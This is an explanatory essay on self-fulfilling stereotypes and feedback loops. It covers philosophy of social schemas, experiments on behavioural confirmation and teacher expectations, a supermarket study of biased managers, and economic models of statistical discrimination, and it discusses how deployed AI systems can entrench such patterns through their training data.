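# Self-fulfilling social schemas and feedback loops through deployed AI systems

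## What a self-fulfilling social schema is

A social schema is a shared, often unspoken set of associations and expectations that guides how people interpret and treat a kind of person or thing. Examples include the expectations that a nurse will be a woman and that a day has three meals. A schema that links members of a social group to traits, roles or abilities is a stereotype. A schema is self-fulfilling when it helps produce the facts that appear to confirm it. People act on the expectation, their actions change how others live, and those changes then look like evidence that the expectation was right all along. Sociologists described this process long before computers could generate text. It has become a question about AI because AI models learn such associations from human text, images and records and repeat them to very large numbers of people. A model might create a stereotype, strengthen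 an existing one, or keep one going that would otherwise have faded (entrenchment). Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

For example, when a child runs a fever, the school office often calls the mother first. She leaves work, collects the child and gets to know the nurse. The father isn't called, so he doesn't get to know the nurse. The next time the office staff need a parent, they expect the mother to come because mothers came when they called before.

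In *Who You Gonna Call?*, the economists Buzard, Gee and Stoddard (2025) measured the first step of this sequence. They emailed 80,071 school principals, nearly all the principals in the United States, in the name of an invented couple looking for a school. Each email gave both parents' phone numbers and asked for a call. The economists randomly varied which parent sent the email and what it said about the parents' availability. About a fifth of the principals called. Of those, 59% called the mother first and 41% the father. The mother got 90% of the calls when the email stated that she was the more available parent, and still got 26% when it stated that the father was.

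Because the parents in the experiment were invented, it could not show whether the calls change parents' habits. Buzard and colleagues say they cannot link the calls directly to the gender earnings gap or tell whether the principals' beliefs about parents were accurate. In a separate survey, though, mothers were more likely than fathers to report that such interruptions had hurt their careers. This makes the second half of the loop plausible, but the experimental evidence covers only the first half.

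### Schemas, practices and ideology

The principals in the 26% had read that the father was easier to reach but rang the mother anyway, which suggests that something besides a guess about availability influenced their choice. The philosopher Sally Haslanger has spent two decades developing an account of what that might be.

Haslanger (2007), in *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!*, treats schemas as shared patterns of perception, thought and behaviour. Each person holds a schema as a set of dispositions to see things a certain way and respond by habit. Psychologists often use "schema" for how an individual's mind organises information, but Haslanger's schemas are public, and a person can know one well and act on it fluently while disliking it. Some schemas are deeper than others, and a deeper one can persist after a surface one has gone. For example, rules about what women may wear have loosened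 a great deal, but men's and women's dress is still more strictly distinguished at more formal occasions.

Haslanger takes from the historian William Sewell the idea that a social structure consists of schemas and resources that sustain each other, where resources include tools, buildings, money, skills and bodily strength. A factory's punch clock is an example. The schema of paying people by the hour gives the clock its function, and workers need the clock to "punch in". Every new worker who uses it learns to think of labour in hours. A school's enrolment form with a single line for a contact number would work in the same way.

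A social practice is a pattern of coordinated behaviour that depends on shared schemas and material resources. *Practice Theory as a Tool for Critical Social Theory* (Haslanger, 2023) uses food as its standard example. People in a given place regard only some edible things as food. Farmers grow those things, shops stock them, cooks learn to prepare them and people's tastes adjust. Someone there who then looks for evidence that grasshoppers are not food will find plenty. Practices don't need a rulebook, and people can take part in them without intending to, but practices are more than regularities because people learn them and adjust to one another.

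This bears on what ideology is. The philosopher Tommie Shelby defines an ideology as a widely held set of beliefs and implicit judgements that misrepresent social reality and, by doing so, keep unjust relations in place. Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, agrees that ideology sustains injustice but denies that it consists of beliefs. People can take part in the same practice for quite different reasons, and the official justification for a practice can change while the behaviour hardly moves. Two people who argue over whether a woman's conduct was "slutty" disagree in belief, yet both rely on a concept that does harm. And a successful ideology need not be false. Most carers are women, as anyone who looks can see, and the observation then seems to justify further decisions about who should do the caring. In Haslanger's later sense, ideology is a set of social meanings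 that organises people unjustly or hides what is valuable, whether or not anyone holds a false belief. (By the time of Haslanger (2021), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, the word "schema" had given way to "social meaning", because readers kept confusing the public pattern with its copy in individual minds.)

*Situated Knowledge and Situated Values* (Haslanger, 2023) describes a case in which nobody needs to be mistaken. A town lets a company drain local springs to bottle the water. The public supply gets worse, which gives residents a good reason to buy bottled water, and their purchases make the original decision look sensible.

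This is less of a problem for Shelby's view than it may seem, because the view concerns "cognitive defects", which can include half-truths and neglected facts as well as falsehoods. Haslanger, for her part, grants that social movements need to refute false beliefs. The two disagree about what happens once people see the error. Shelby expects the unjust arrangement to become less stable, other things being equal. Haslanger points to households whose members sincerely believe in equality but where women still do far more than their share of the housework and care. The principals who called the mother after reading that the father was available fit that pattern, although the experiment can't show whether they acted from a norm, a routine or a preference.

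The crop-tops in the 2007 paper's title come from an imagined argument between a twelve-year-old girl and her parents. She wants a top that leaves her midriff bare, and says that everyone knows crop-tops are cute and that she doesn't want to be a dork in a track suit. Her parents answer that the tops are not cute and that a track suit won't make her a dork. The daughter's claim is correct as a description of the seventh grade, because the pupils' reactions determine who counts as cute or a dork, and a girl who ignores them will suffer for it. The shared belief that girls are wearing crop-tops this spring is itself part of the fashion, and it also causes more girls to buy them.

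Yet the parents have a point too. The fashion sexualises young girls and marginalises others, and it would lose its influence if the pupils stopped sorting one another in these terms. Haslanger finds this puzzling because one should believe what is true, but here believing it helps to make it true, and it would be better if it were not true. Telling the girl that she has her facts wrong doesn't address this difficulty. Neither does telling her to think for herself, because one girl's change of mind doesn't change the school's schema. Haslanger's tentative answer is that "crop-tops are cute" can be true relative to the pupils' social world and false relative to the parents'. A real criticism would then have to start from ground that both sides share, and Haslanger admits that the conditions for such common ground still need working out.

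### What a self-fulfilling prophecy requires

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). It begins with "a false definition of the situation", which prompts new behaviour that makes the false idea come true. Merton's example is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is unsound, and some depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms others, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails by the end of the following day, and those who started the rumour can point to the failure as proof. Merton called this lasting appearance of having been right a "reign of error".

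A prophecy is self-fulfilling only if the expectation causes the outcome. Astronomers correctly predict the return of Halley's comet, but their predictions don't affect its orbit. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) turns this condition into a test, using the example of a teacher and a pupil. The teacher believes that the pupil is able and therefore teaches the pupil differently, and because of that teaching the pupil does well. The prophecy fulfilled itself if the same pupil would have turned out mediocre had the teacher believed the pupil was mediocre. If the pupil would have done well regardless, the teacher had merely judged correctly. The pupil must also really change, since a teacher who only imagines improvement shows confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one expects.

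Phrasing the test this way also avoids a problem in Merton's wording. Merton required the initial belief to be false, but sometimes there is no prior fact that could make it true or false. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was really peaceful beforehand. Biggs therefore includes arbitrary beliefs as well as false ones, where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. For stereotypes, it also helps to allow for degrees. Mothers might answer the phone somewhat more often than fathers even if schools rang both equally, and schools that ring mothers more often might then widen that difference. A workable definition of a self-fulfilling social schema is an expectation that brings about the expected outcome, when that outcome would otherwise not have occurred or not to that degree.

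Merton's main interest was race in America, and the best example in his essay is the exclusion of Black workers from trade unions. White unionists kept Black workers out on the ground that they broke strikes, but the exclusion itself led to strikebreaking. Shut out of the unions and most jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. Merton reports that Black strikebreaking all but disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers, which provides a rough test of this explanation.

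Another of Merton's cases is a weaker example of a self-fulfilling belief. White officials underfunded Black schools, believing that Black children were less able, and then cited the poor results as evidence. Biggs asks whether those officials would have funded the schools equally if they had come to believe the children were equally able, and suspects that the belief was largely an excuse for hatred and fear. If so, the injustice was just as real, but the belief was not its main cause, and correcting the belief would have changed little. Any claim that a stereotype caused an outcome can be challenged in the same way, whether the stereotype came from a person or an AI system.

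Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved mistake their belief for a response to the facts, when it helped to create them. This rules out conventions such as keeping left in Britain, where drivers know they do it because other drivers do. The pupils who wear crop-tops fall between the driver and the depositor, since they know that fashion depends on what people wear but still experience the tops as simply cute.

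### Causing and constituting

The belief about crop-tops caused girls to buy them, and it was also part of what being in fashion consisted of. Philosophers of social construction distinguish these two roles.

In causal construction, social factors cause a thing to exist or to have the features typical of its kind. For example, teachers who expect little of some pupils and teach them less may produce weaker readers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008), people's concepts or social activity constitutively construct something when it could not be a thing of that kind without them. A watch that had no maker would still have the inner workings of a watch, but on the philosopher John Searle's view, a gathering that nobody recognised as a cocktail party would not be one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinds of Social Construction*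 (2014) lists wives, professors and landlords among the kinds that exist only within social relations.

Both processes can act on the same person. Suppose a bank's software labels an applicant "high risk". Under the bank's rules, the label immediately makes the applicant a high-risk customer, even if nothing about their finances has changed. If the bank then charges a higher interest rate and the applicant defaults because of it, the label has also caused the behaviour it predicted. The bank can remove the high-risk status by editing a record, but that would not undo the default.

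### How a model learns, and three ways its output can come back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes how developers build the models behind chatbots and image generators. They first collect and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they use these examples to adjust a neural network (a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections) until it captures regularities in the material, which can include how often words like "nurse" and "she" appear together. In post-training, they refine the model on narrower sets of examples and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. They then add an interface, filters and tools such as web search, and release the product. After release, they study how people use it, fine-tune it further and connect it to newer information. Some training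 material now comes from other models, either as artificial data or through distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. Human associations can thus enter a model through the collected material and the raters' preferences. They reach the public when the product is released, and they can return through user feedback or text that people have published with a model's help, or pass directly from one model to the next.

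Systems that rank job applicants or recommend videos do narrower work, but their developers often retrain them on records that the systems' own decisions have shaped. The changes a decision causes before it enters the training data matter a good deal. For example, a school district might install software that suggests which parent to call, and train it on past call logs.

In the simplest loop, only the data change. The logs contain mostly calls to mothers, so the software suggests mothers, the office rings them, and the new logs contain even more calls to mothers. When the software is retrained on these logs, it suggests mothers with greater confidence, although parents are no more or less willing to answer than before. If the office rang parents at random for a month, it might find that fathers pick up just as readily, and that the logs had only recorded whom the school chose to call.

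In a second kind of loop, the software changes people's behaviour and outcomes. After a few years of these calls, some mothers have moved to jobs they can leave at short notice, and some fathers have taken jobs where they cannot answer a phone. If the district called parents at random for a month, it would now find that mothers really are easier to reach. The software's predictions have become accurate, but checking their accuracy cannot show that the software helped to make them so. Someone would have to compare the district with a similar one that had never used the software.

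Researchers who study automated decisions make finer distinctions. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), which reviews 24 recent papers, names five loops according to which part of the system a decision feeds back into: the sampling of people, the individual, the recorded features, the model, or the outcome. The sampling and model loops can run without anyone changing their behaviour, while the individual and outcome loops involve changes in people's lives. The feature loop is harder to classify, because recorded features can change either because the person has changed or because the method of measurement has.

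The third kind of loop changes the categories themselves, and none of the five covers it. It is the kind closest to what the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping effects. Suppose the software needs exactly one name per child, so the district adds a field for the "primary parent". Saving the form makes someone the primary parent, which is a very small case of constitutive construction. Then parents start using the term for themselves, employers ask about it, and separating couples fight over it. Soon a primary parent is someone with duties and a reputation, and the district revises the field to match. A month of random calls would still show who answers the phone, but that is now only part of what the field records.

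## How one person's expectation changes another's behaviour

Buzard and colleagues measured how principals treat parents, but not how parents respond. Psychologists have studied that next step in laboratories since the 1970s. They call it behavioural confirmation when one person's expectation leads another to behave as expected.

Suppose a manager expects a new colleague to be unfriendly. The manager keeps their conversations short and rarely stops at the colleague's desk. The colleague notices this and stops starting conversations. The manager then sees someone who never says hello and concludes that the first impression was right. This process has four steps (expectation, treatment, response and interpretation), and it can stop at any of them. The manager may be polite to everyone, the colleague may be cheerful anyway, or the manager may notice the colleague chatting with other people.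 To demonstrate the whole process, an experimenter has to plant or measure an expectation, record how the person who holds it behaves, and have someone who doesn't know about the expectation judge the response.

### Telephone calls, interviews and shared tasks

Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid (1977) paired 51 men with 51 women, students who had never met, for ten-minute telephone conversations. Each man first received a photograph that was supposedly of his partner but actually showed another woman, chosen at random to be either attractive or unattractive. The women knew nothing about the photographs. Judges who heard only the women's half of the recorded conversations rated the women whose partners believed them to be attractive as friendlier, more likeable and more sociable than the rest. Judges who heard only the men's half rated the men who expected an attractive partner as warmer. Because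 the photographs were assigned at random, the men's beliefs must have caused the difference in the women's behaviour.

*The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* (Word, Zanna and Cooper, 1974) showed in two experiments how a job interviewer's manner can change an applicant's behaviour. In the first, white students interviewed Black and white applicants who had been trained to behave alike. With the Black applicants, the interviewers sat further away, stumbled over their words about 50% more often, and finished in a little over nine minutes rather than nearly thirteen. In the second, trained interviewers treated white applicants the way either the Black or the white applicants had been treated in the first. Judges thought the applicants who got the colder treatment were more nervous and did worse. Those applicants also sat further away and found their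 interviewers less friendly.

Word and colleagues cleverly used only white applicants in the second experiment, so the poorer performance had to come from the treatment. But no single interview showed the whole process, because the interviewers who had kept their distance from Black applicants in the first experiment never met the applicants whose performance suffered in the second. Word and colleagues also did not measure what the first group of interviewers believed about Black people, but inferred it from the interviewers' behaviour.

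Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002), in *Implicit and Explicit Prejudice and Interracial Interaction*, measured white participants' racial attitudes in two ways. Answers to a questionnaire about race predicted how friendly the participants' words were when they talked to a Black partner. A reaction-time test, designed to pick up associations that people don't report, predicted how friendly they looked. The participants judged their own friendliness by what they had said, while their partners paid more attention to how the participants had acted. A white interviewer could therefore leave thinking that the conversation had gone well, when the applicant had spent it reacting to the interviewer's discomfort.

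People can also come to choose what others expect of them. Skrypnek and Snyder (1982), in *On the self-perpetuating nature of stereotypes about women and men*, put a man and a woman in separate rooms and asked them to divide up a set of jobs, some stereotypically masculine and some feminine. The men who believed their partner was another man gave that partner more of the masculine jobs. In a later round, the women who had been taken for men chose more masculine jobs for themselves, without their partners having to push them.

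In all of these experiments the other person's behaviour changed. Darley and Gross (1983) distinguish this from cases where a perceiver merely interprets the same behaviour to fit an expectation. They showed students a film of a girl taking a test, answering some hard questions correctly and getting some easy ones wrong. Students who had previously seen her in a wealthy neighbourhood judged her to be performing above her school grade, while those who had seen her in a poor one judged her to be below it. Biggs excludes this kind of confirmation bias from the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Perceivers find it hard to tell this bias from a real change in behaviour, so a teacher's or manager's own report that an expectation came true is poor evidence that anyone changed.

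### Teachers and pupils

In the best-known experiment on expectations, described in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) gave pupils at a Californian elementary school an ability test and told their teachers that it could identify children who were about to "bloom". They then gave the teachers the names of about one pupil in five, chosen at random. When the children took the test again eight months later, the named pupils had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and their classmates 8.4. Nearly all of the difference came from the first two grades. Named pupils in the first grade gained about 27 points against 12 for the others, and those in the second grade gained 16.5 against 7. In the four older grades, being named made no difference.

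The psychologist Robert Thorndike, reviewing the book in 1968, objected that the test could not measure young children properly. One class of nineteen pupils had an average reasoning IQ of 31, a score so low that the children can hardly have understood the task. If scores in the early grades were that unreliable, the large gains there might mean very little, and without those gains there was no overall effect. Rosenthal and Jacobson also hadn't observed any lessons, so nobody knew what, if anything, the teachers had done differently.

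Later experiments also found that teachers' expectations affect pupils' IQ scores, but by less than first claimed. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) pooled 18 studies in which researchers gave teachers false information about their pupils and then measured the pupils' IQ. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, or less than two IQ points. It was larger when teachers had only just met the children and close to zero when they had known them for more than two weeks, probably because those teachers had already seen enough of the children's work to judge their ability for themselves.

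Rosenthal and Jacobson only raised expectations, because deliberately lowering them would have been unethical, so their experiment can't show directly that low expectations do harm. Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2020), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, studied that question using an American survey in which two teachers each predicted how far the same student would go in education. Using cases where the two teachers disagreed, the economists estimate that a student is about 1.2% more likely to complete college when a teacher's expectation of college completion is 10% higher. Most teachers were too optimistic, but white teachers were more so about white students than about Black students, so Black students received less of the optimism that appears to help. The estimate depends on treating the disagreements as mistakes, but one of the teachers may have known the student better.

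### Cashiers under biased managers

Employees have more at stake than volunteers in a ten-minute conversation, and they may know their managers well. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied cashiers on six-month contracts at a French supermarket chain, where the scheduling system created conditions close to an experiment. The cashiers couldn't request shifts. A computer program set their hours to match the expected number of customers, so they worked under different managers on different days and couldn't choose which. The economists used daily records for 204 of these cashiers in 34 stores. French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so they counted the 28% of cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names as minority workers.

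An implicit association test measured the managers' expectations. Managers sorted names and adjectives to the left or right of a screen as quickly as possible. They got a higher bias score if they were faster when "Ahmed" and "incompetent" went on the same side than when "Jean" and "incompetent" did. By the usual thresholds, two-thirds of the managers had a moderate to severe bias against North African names, and 9% had little or none.

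Biased managers might simply manage everyone badly, so the economists measured how much minority cashiers' work changed from one manager to another and subtracted the change in other cashiers' work. When a manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers' absence rate rose by about one percentage point relative to their colleagues', a large increase given the average rate of 1.6%. When they did come in, they scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, against an average of 18.5, and took about 1.2 seconds longer between customers. They also left nearly four minutes earlier, mainly because they stayed on less often after their shifts. Glover and colleagues estimate that this cost them 2.5% of their pay.

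The explanation that best fits the evidence is that biased managers kept away from minority cashiers, much as the interviewers in the 1974 experiment sat further from Black applicants. The managers do not seem to have been unkind. In a telephone survey, minority workers did not report that biased managers had disliked them or given them worse registers. Biased managers also assigned them less cleaning, the job cashiers usually like least. Minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember a biased manager, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items a minute under managers they remembered. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because only half of the former cashiers answered the survey and the difference in remembering was small and imprecise.

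Minority cashiers performed about as well as other cashiers on average, so the chain's managers could have missed this effect in their average figures. It appears only when one separates the days by manager. The table compares minority cashiers with other cashiers in the same store.

| Days included | Absence rate (percentage points) | Items scanned per minute | Customers served per day |
|---|---|---|---|
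| All days | −0.4 | +0.28 | +2.8 |
| Mostly unbiased managers | −1.3 | +0.75 | +13.9 |
| Mostly biased managers | −0.5 | +0.01 | +2.2 |

Only the differences in the middle row are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference in absence is only barely so. The average majority cashier served 162 customers a day. Under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 9% more and were half as likely to be absent. Under biased managers, their lead almost disappeared. The two groups' averages were equal because minority cashiers were better at the job to begin with but usually worked for managers who lowered their performance.

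Why would they have been better? Probably because the chain had set them a higher bar at hiring. Minority cashiers were three times as likely as others to have studied beyond high school (16% against 5%). A recruiter who cares only about speed, and sees that minority recruits achieve less than their qualifications would predict, has a reason to hire only the strongest minority applicants. Glover and colleagues find their data consistent with this, although they cannot fully rule out plain dislike of minority applicants. If they are right, the prophecy fulfils itself at the recruiter's desk. A manager who thought that minority cashiers were slower than their colleagues would have found no support in the averages, but a recruiter comparing equally qualified applicants would have. (The economists Coate and Loury had earlier modelled a related loop, in which employers' low expectations discourage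 workers from acquiring skills.)

Minority cashiers scanned slightly more slowly for the rest of the week after a day with a more biased manager, which suggests that they were not saving their energy for the managers they preferred. If they had been, their good days would be little evidence of their ability. Two other doubts are harder to remove. The managers took the bias test an average of 17 months after the working days in the data, so earlier trouble with minority staff might have caused the bias instead of resulting from it. The comparison with unbiased managers also depends on only 482 of the 4,371 working days, because there were so few unbiased managers. On the other hand, the test is noisy (the same person's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.56), which tends to make a real effect look smaller than it is.

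### Stereotyping without prejudice

The French managers were biased, but Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, asked whether stereotyped behaviour could take hold where nobody dislikes anybody and everyone just needs to coordinate. They simulated a market in which each "agent" was a small neural network that could chop wood, mine stone or build houses, and that adjusted its behaviour to earn more points. Skilled choppers succeeded at chopping 75% of the time and at mining 25% of the time, and skilled miners the reverse. To make a sale, an agent needed another network, the "market decider", to guess correctly whether it was bringing wood or stone. Both earned a point if the guess was right; otherwise the sale fell through and the decider lost a point.

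The decider identified agents by a 16-digit code. When the codes were random, it learned to recognise individuals, and its guesses matched their skills 95% of the time. The psychologists then turned three of the digits into a group label. In one group skilled choppers outnumbered skilled miners by two to one, and in another the ratio was reversed. The remaining digits still identified each agent, but the group pattern was quicker to learn, so the decider guessed "wood" for members of the chopping group before it had learned which of them were miners. Because those miners often failed to sell stone, they shifted towards offering wood, which they were bad at collecting. Each sale of wood then strengthened the decider's expectation that members of the group would offer it.

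The decider relied much more on group membership when the population was larger. Among 30 agents, it still judged the miners in the chopping group mostly by their own skill. Among 600, it judged them almost entirely by their group, because it takes longer to learn about each individual in a larger population, but no longer to learn about the group label.

The psychologists then replaced the agents, a fifth at a time, with newcomers whose skills had nothing to do with their label. By the end, choppers and miners were equally common in both groups, yet the agents' behaviour had become more stereotyped than before. The agents also earned fewer points in total, because more of them were doing work they were bad at. Finally, the psychologists replaced the decider with an untrained network, which learned the old stereotype from the agents' behaviour. The stereotype began with a real difference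 between the groups, so the simulation is evidence that coordination can exaggerate an existing difference and keep the pattern going after the difference is gone.

People behaved much as the networks had. Gelpí and colleagues recruited 447 adults online to play either a worker or the decider. The workers all had the skill that was in the minority in their group. Their odds of bringing the material they were good at collecting were less than a tenth as high when the decider expected the other material, and those odds fell further as the game went on. Deciders based their guesses on a worker's group and thought the groups really differed. After every original agent had been replaced, deciders overestimated how common the typical skill was in a group by 19 percentage points. About 41% of deciders called this world fair, and 13% called it somewhat unfair.

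How much the players stereotyped did not depend meaningfully on their scores on two standard questionnaires, one about defending the existing social system and the other about favouring group hierarchy. They had seen the groups behave differently and concluded that the groups were different. However, they played against recordings from one run of the simulation rather than against one another, so although the experiment shows that people will carry out each half of the loop, no group of people completed the whole loop.

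### How large the effects are and how long they last

The psychologist Lee Jussim thinks the field has made far too much of findings like these. In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), he accepts that self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful, but concludes that on average they are "weak, fragile, and fleeting". He thinks expectations about people usually match reality because they reflect it. Laboratory studies tend to hide this, because the experimenter gives one stranger a false belief about another and withholds the information that would normally correct it. Whether expectations are also accurate when they are stereotypes of whole groups is disputed.

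The classroom research gives this argument a good deal of support. Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed more than three decades of studies and put the typical self-fulfilling effect at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. Even at the higher figure, teachers' expectations would account for only about 4% of the variation in pupils' results. The effects were also more likely to fade over the years than to build up. In Rosenthal and Jacobson's own study, the youngest "bloomers" lost their advantage the following year, when they had new teachers.

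Behaviour produced by another person's expectation may last longer if people come to see it as part of who they are. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, had pairs of students play a competitive game in which they could disturb each other with loud noise. Players whose opponent expected them to be hostile did become more hostile. Each of them then played a second opponent who had no such expectation. Players whom the psychologists had encouraged to see their conduct as a reflection of their character remained more hostile, while those who attributed it to the situation did not.

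A more basic reason for caution in applying the classroom results to stereotypes is that the expectation Rosenthal and Jacobson planted was tied to one teacher and one list of names. The next teacher had never seen the list, so nothing kept the expectation going. But the next teacher may well share a stereotype, and so may the sports coach and the first employer. Among the French cashiers, for example, most of a biased manager's effect ended with the shift, but on about four days in five the next manager was also biased. A study that compares pupils or workers under different supervisors can't detect the effect of anything those supervisors all have in common. The small estimates could therefore be correct and still understate the effect of a widely shared stereotype. This doesn't show that they do, and nobody has measured the size of any understatement.

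Tappin, McKay and Abrams (2017), in *Choosing the right level of analysis*, call Jussim's conclusion premature and too reductionist, because stereotypes also shape society through collective action, which research on pairs of people leaves out. In Merton's example, trade unions' exclusion of Black workers would have led to strikebreaking however warmly any particular unionist behaved in conversation. The objection is fair, but it partly addresses a different question. Jussim's estimates may still be right about what happens between a teacher and a pupil. The effects of exclusion need their own evidence, which must also rule out that the stereotype was merely an excuse, as Biggs suspected in the case of the underfunded schools.

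The two sides agree more about when expectations have large effects. Expectations matter most when the person who holds them knows little else about the other person, which is why the false information worked on teachers who had just met their pupils and why the simulated decision-maker stereotyped more in a bigger population. The effects are also larger when the person who holds the expectation controls something the other needs, such as a sale or a job. Jussim and Harber think that powerful effects may occur mainly among pupils from stigmatised groups, in which case a small average effect would hide harm that falls mostly on those pupils. Among the French cashiers, the harm was concentrated in the stores with the fewest minority workers. Glover and colleagues suggest that managers in those stores could more easily avoid the minority workers.

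## How an expectation becomes a stable state of affairs

Experience pulls beliefs towards the facts. False information about pupils had little effect on teachers who already knew them. Employers also have the chance and the incentive to correct their stereotypes, because they meet many members of a group over many years and lose money when they misjudge people. But experience does not correct a stereotype if the facts have already changed to match it. Economists, and more recently computer scientists, have worked out when this can happen.

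### Forecasts that come true once published

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon the same year, that a forecaster can allow for the reaction and publish the number that the reaction will make true (retold in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

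The forecast ŷ and the outcome y are both between 0 and 1. The response function R gives the outcome that follows each forecast, so y = R(ŷ). A forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes ŷ a fixed point of R. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate gets 30% of the vote plus 0.4 points for every point in a published forecast. A forecast of 50% then comes true, whereas a forecast of 30% produces a result of 42%.

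If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, it must have at least one fixed point. Simon's argument can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal marking where the two are equal. The curve of R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal at least once.

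The theorem doesn't establish how many fixed points there are or whether they are desirable. A curve that bends can cross the diagonal several times, and a forecast at any of the crossings would prove correct. Where a rising curve is flatter than the diagonal, a forecast slightly off the crossing produces an outcome closer to it, so people who keep correcting their forecasts end up back at the crossing. Where the curve is steeper than the diagonal, the errors grow. A stereotype can therefore survive among people who learn from evidence if it is at a crossing where the curve is flatter than the diagonal.

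### Employers' beliefs and workers' training

In economics, statistical discrimination means using someone's group as a clue to something hidden, such as skill. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) traces two versions to the early 1970s. Edmund Phelps assumed that groups already differed, either in average skill or in how precisely employers could measure it. Kenneth Arrow showed that identical groups could end up different, because workers choose whether to acquire skills and employers' beliefs affect whether acquiring them is worth the effort. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) uses Arrow's idea in a model of who gets the better jobs.

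In the model, workers first decide whether to pay for training, which costs some of them more than others. Each worker then meets a random employer, who sees the worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker has trained, and decides whether to offer a demanding job. Every worker wants that job, but the employer gains if the worker is qualified and loses if not. An employer who thinks that few members of a group are qualified will require a better test result from them. That standard determines how much training improves a worker's chances of getting the job, which affects how many workers train and therefore whether the employer's belief is correct.

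A belief π about the share of qualified workers confirms itself when π = G(B(s(π))). Here s(π) is the standard an employer with that belief sets, B is the value of training to a worker who faces that standard, and G is the share of workers whose training costs no more than that value. This is the fixed-point condition again, with workers' training decisions as the response. Economists call the result a self-confirming equilibrium, in which people act on a belief and the results match it.

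Suppose there are two groups of workers, greens and purples. In both, training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the job is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Qualified workers get an unclear test result 80% of the time and otherwise pass. Unqualified workers get an unclear result 40% of the time and otherwise fail. An employer gains as much from hiring a qualified worker as it loses from hiring an unqualified one. Employers hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails, so their beliefs matter only when the result is unclear.

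Suppose employers believe that 60% of greens are qualified. Out of 100 greens, they expect 48 qualified workers with unclear results (80% of 60) and 16 unqualified ones (40% of 40). They therefore expect three in four greens with unclear results to be qualified, and hire all of them. A green who trains is certain to get the job, while one who doesn't gets it 40% of the time. Training raises the chance by 60 percentage points, so it is worth 0.6. Since training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 60% of greens train, which is the share employers expected.

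Suppose the same employers believe that only 20% of purples are qualified. Out of 100 purples, they expect unclear results from 16 qualified workers and 32 unqualified ones, so they turn away purples with unclear results. The rest follows in the same way.

| | Greens | Purples |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' belief about the share qualified | 60% | 20% |
| Share of unclear results that come from qualified workers | 75% | 33% |
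| Employers' decision on an unclear result | Hire | Reject |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 20% |
| Chance of the job without training | 40% | 0% |
| Value of training | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share who train | 60% | 20% |
| Share who get the job | 76% | 4% |

Both beliefs are correct, though the groups started out identical. Employers who start with a belief below one-third end up at 20%, and those who start above it end up at 60%. At a belief of one-third, an unclear result is equally likely to come from a qualified or an unqualified worker.

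Nobody gains from the lower belief. If a good hire is worth 1 to the employer, the average green applicant brings in 0.44 and the average purple applicant 0.04. But no employer can change this alone. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's change of policy doesn't affect their decision. An employer who hired purples with unclear results would find two-thirds of them unqualified, lose money, and become more convinced of the lower belief. In the French supermarkets, a biased manager affected people's work on the day, but here the harm is done before employer and worker meet.

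The employers in this model are right about how many purples are qualified. They would be mistaken only if they also concluded that purples were less capable of becoming qualified, as Coate and Loury think people who hold stereotypes often do. The model doesn't require that mistake. Even if every employer understood the whole mechanism, each would still have to take the existing pool of workers as given.

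To get this result, Coate and Loury assume that all employers share one belief, that workers know what standard awaits them and that the job pays both groups the same fixed wage. They also leave out competition, which might drive out employers with costly beliefs. The groups in their model don't affect each other, so greens would lose nothing if purples moved up to 60%. Fang and Moro describe other models in which groups specialise in different tasks within the same economy, so one group's gain can be the other's loss. They add that most models of this family explain why an inequality lasts but attribute its origin to history. The arithmetic above likewise doesn't determine which of the two groups ends up at 20%.

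### What a quota does to the belief

If a stereotype persists because no employer can change it alone, a law that binds all of them seems the natural remedy. The simplest law would require employers to treat workers with equal test results equally. Coate and Loury agree that this would work, but a regulator can rarely see everything an employer sees. Their example is an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. They therefore study a quota, which requires employers to give the job to the same share of each group.

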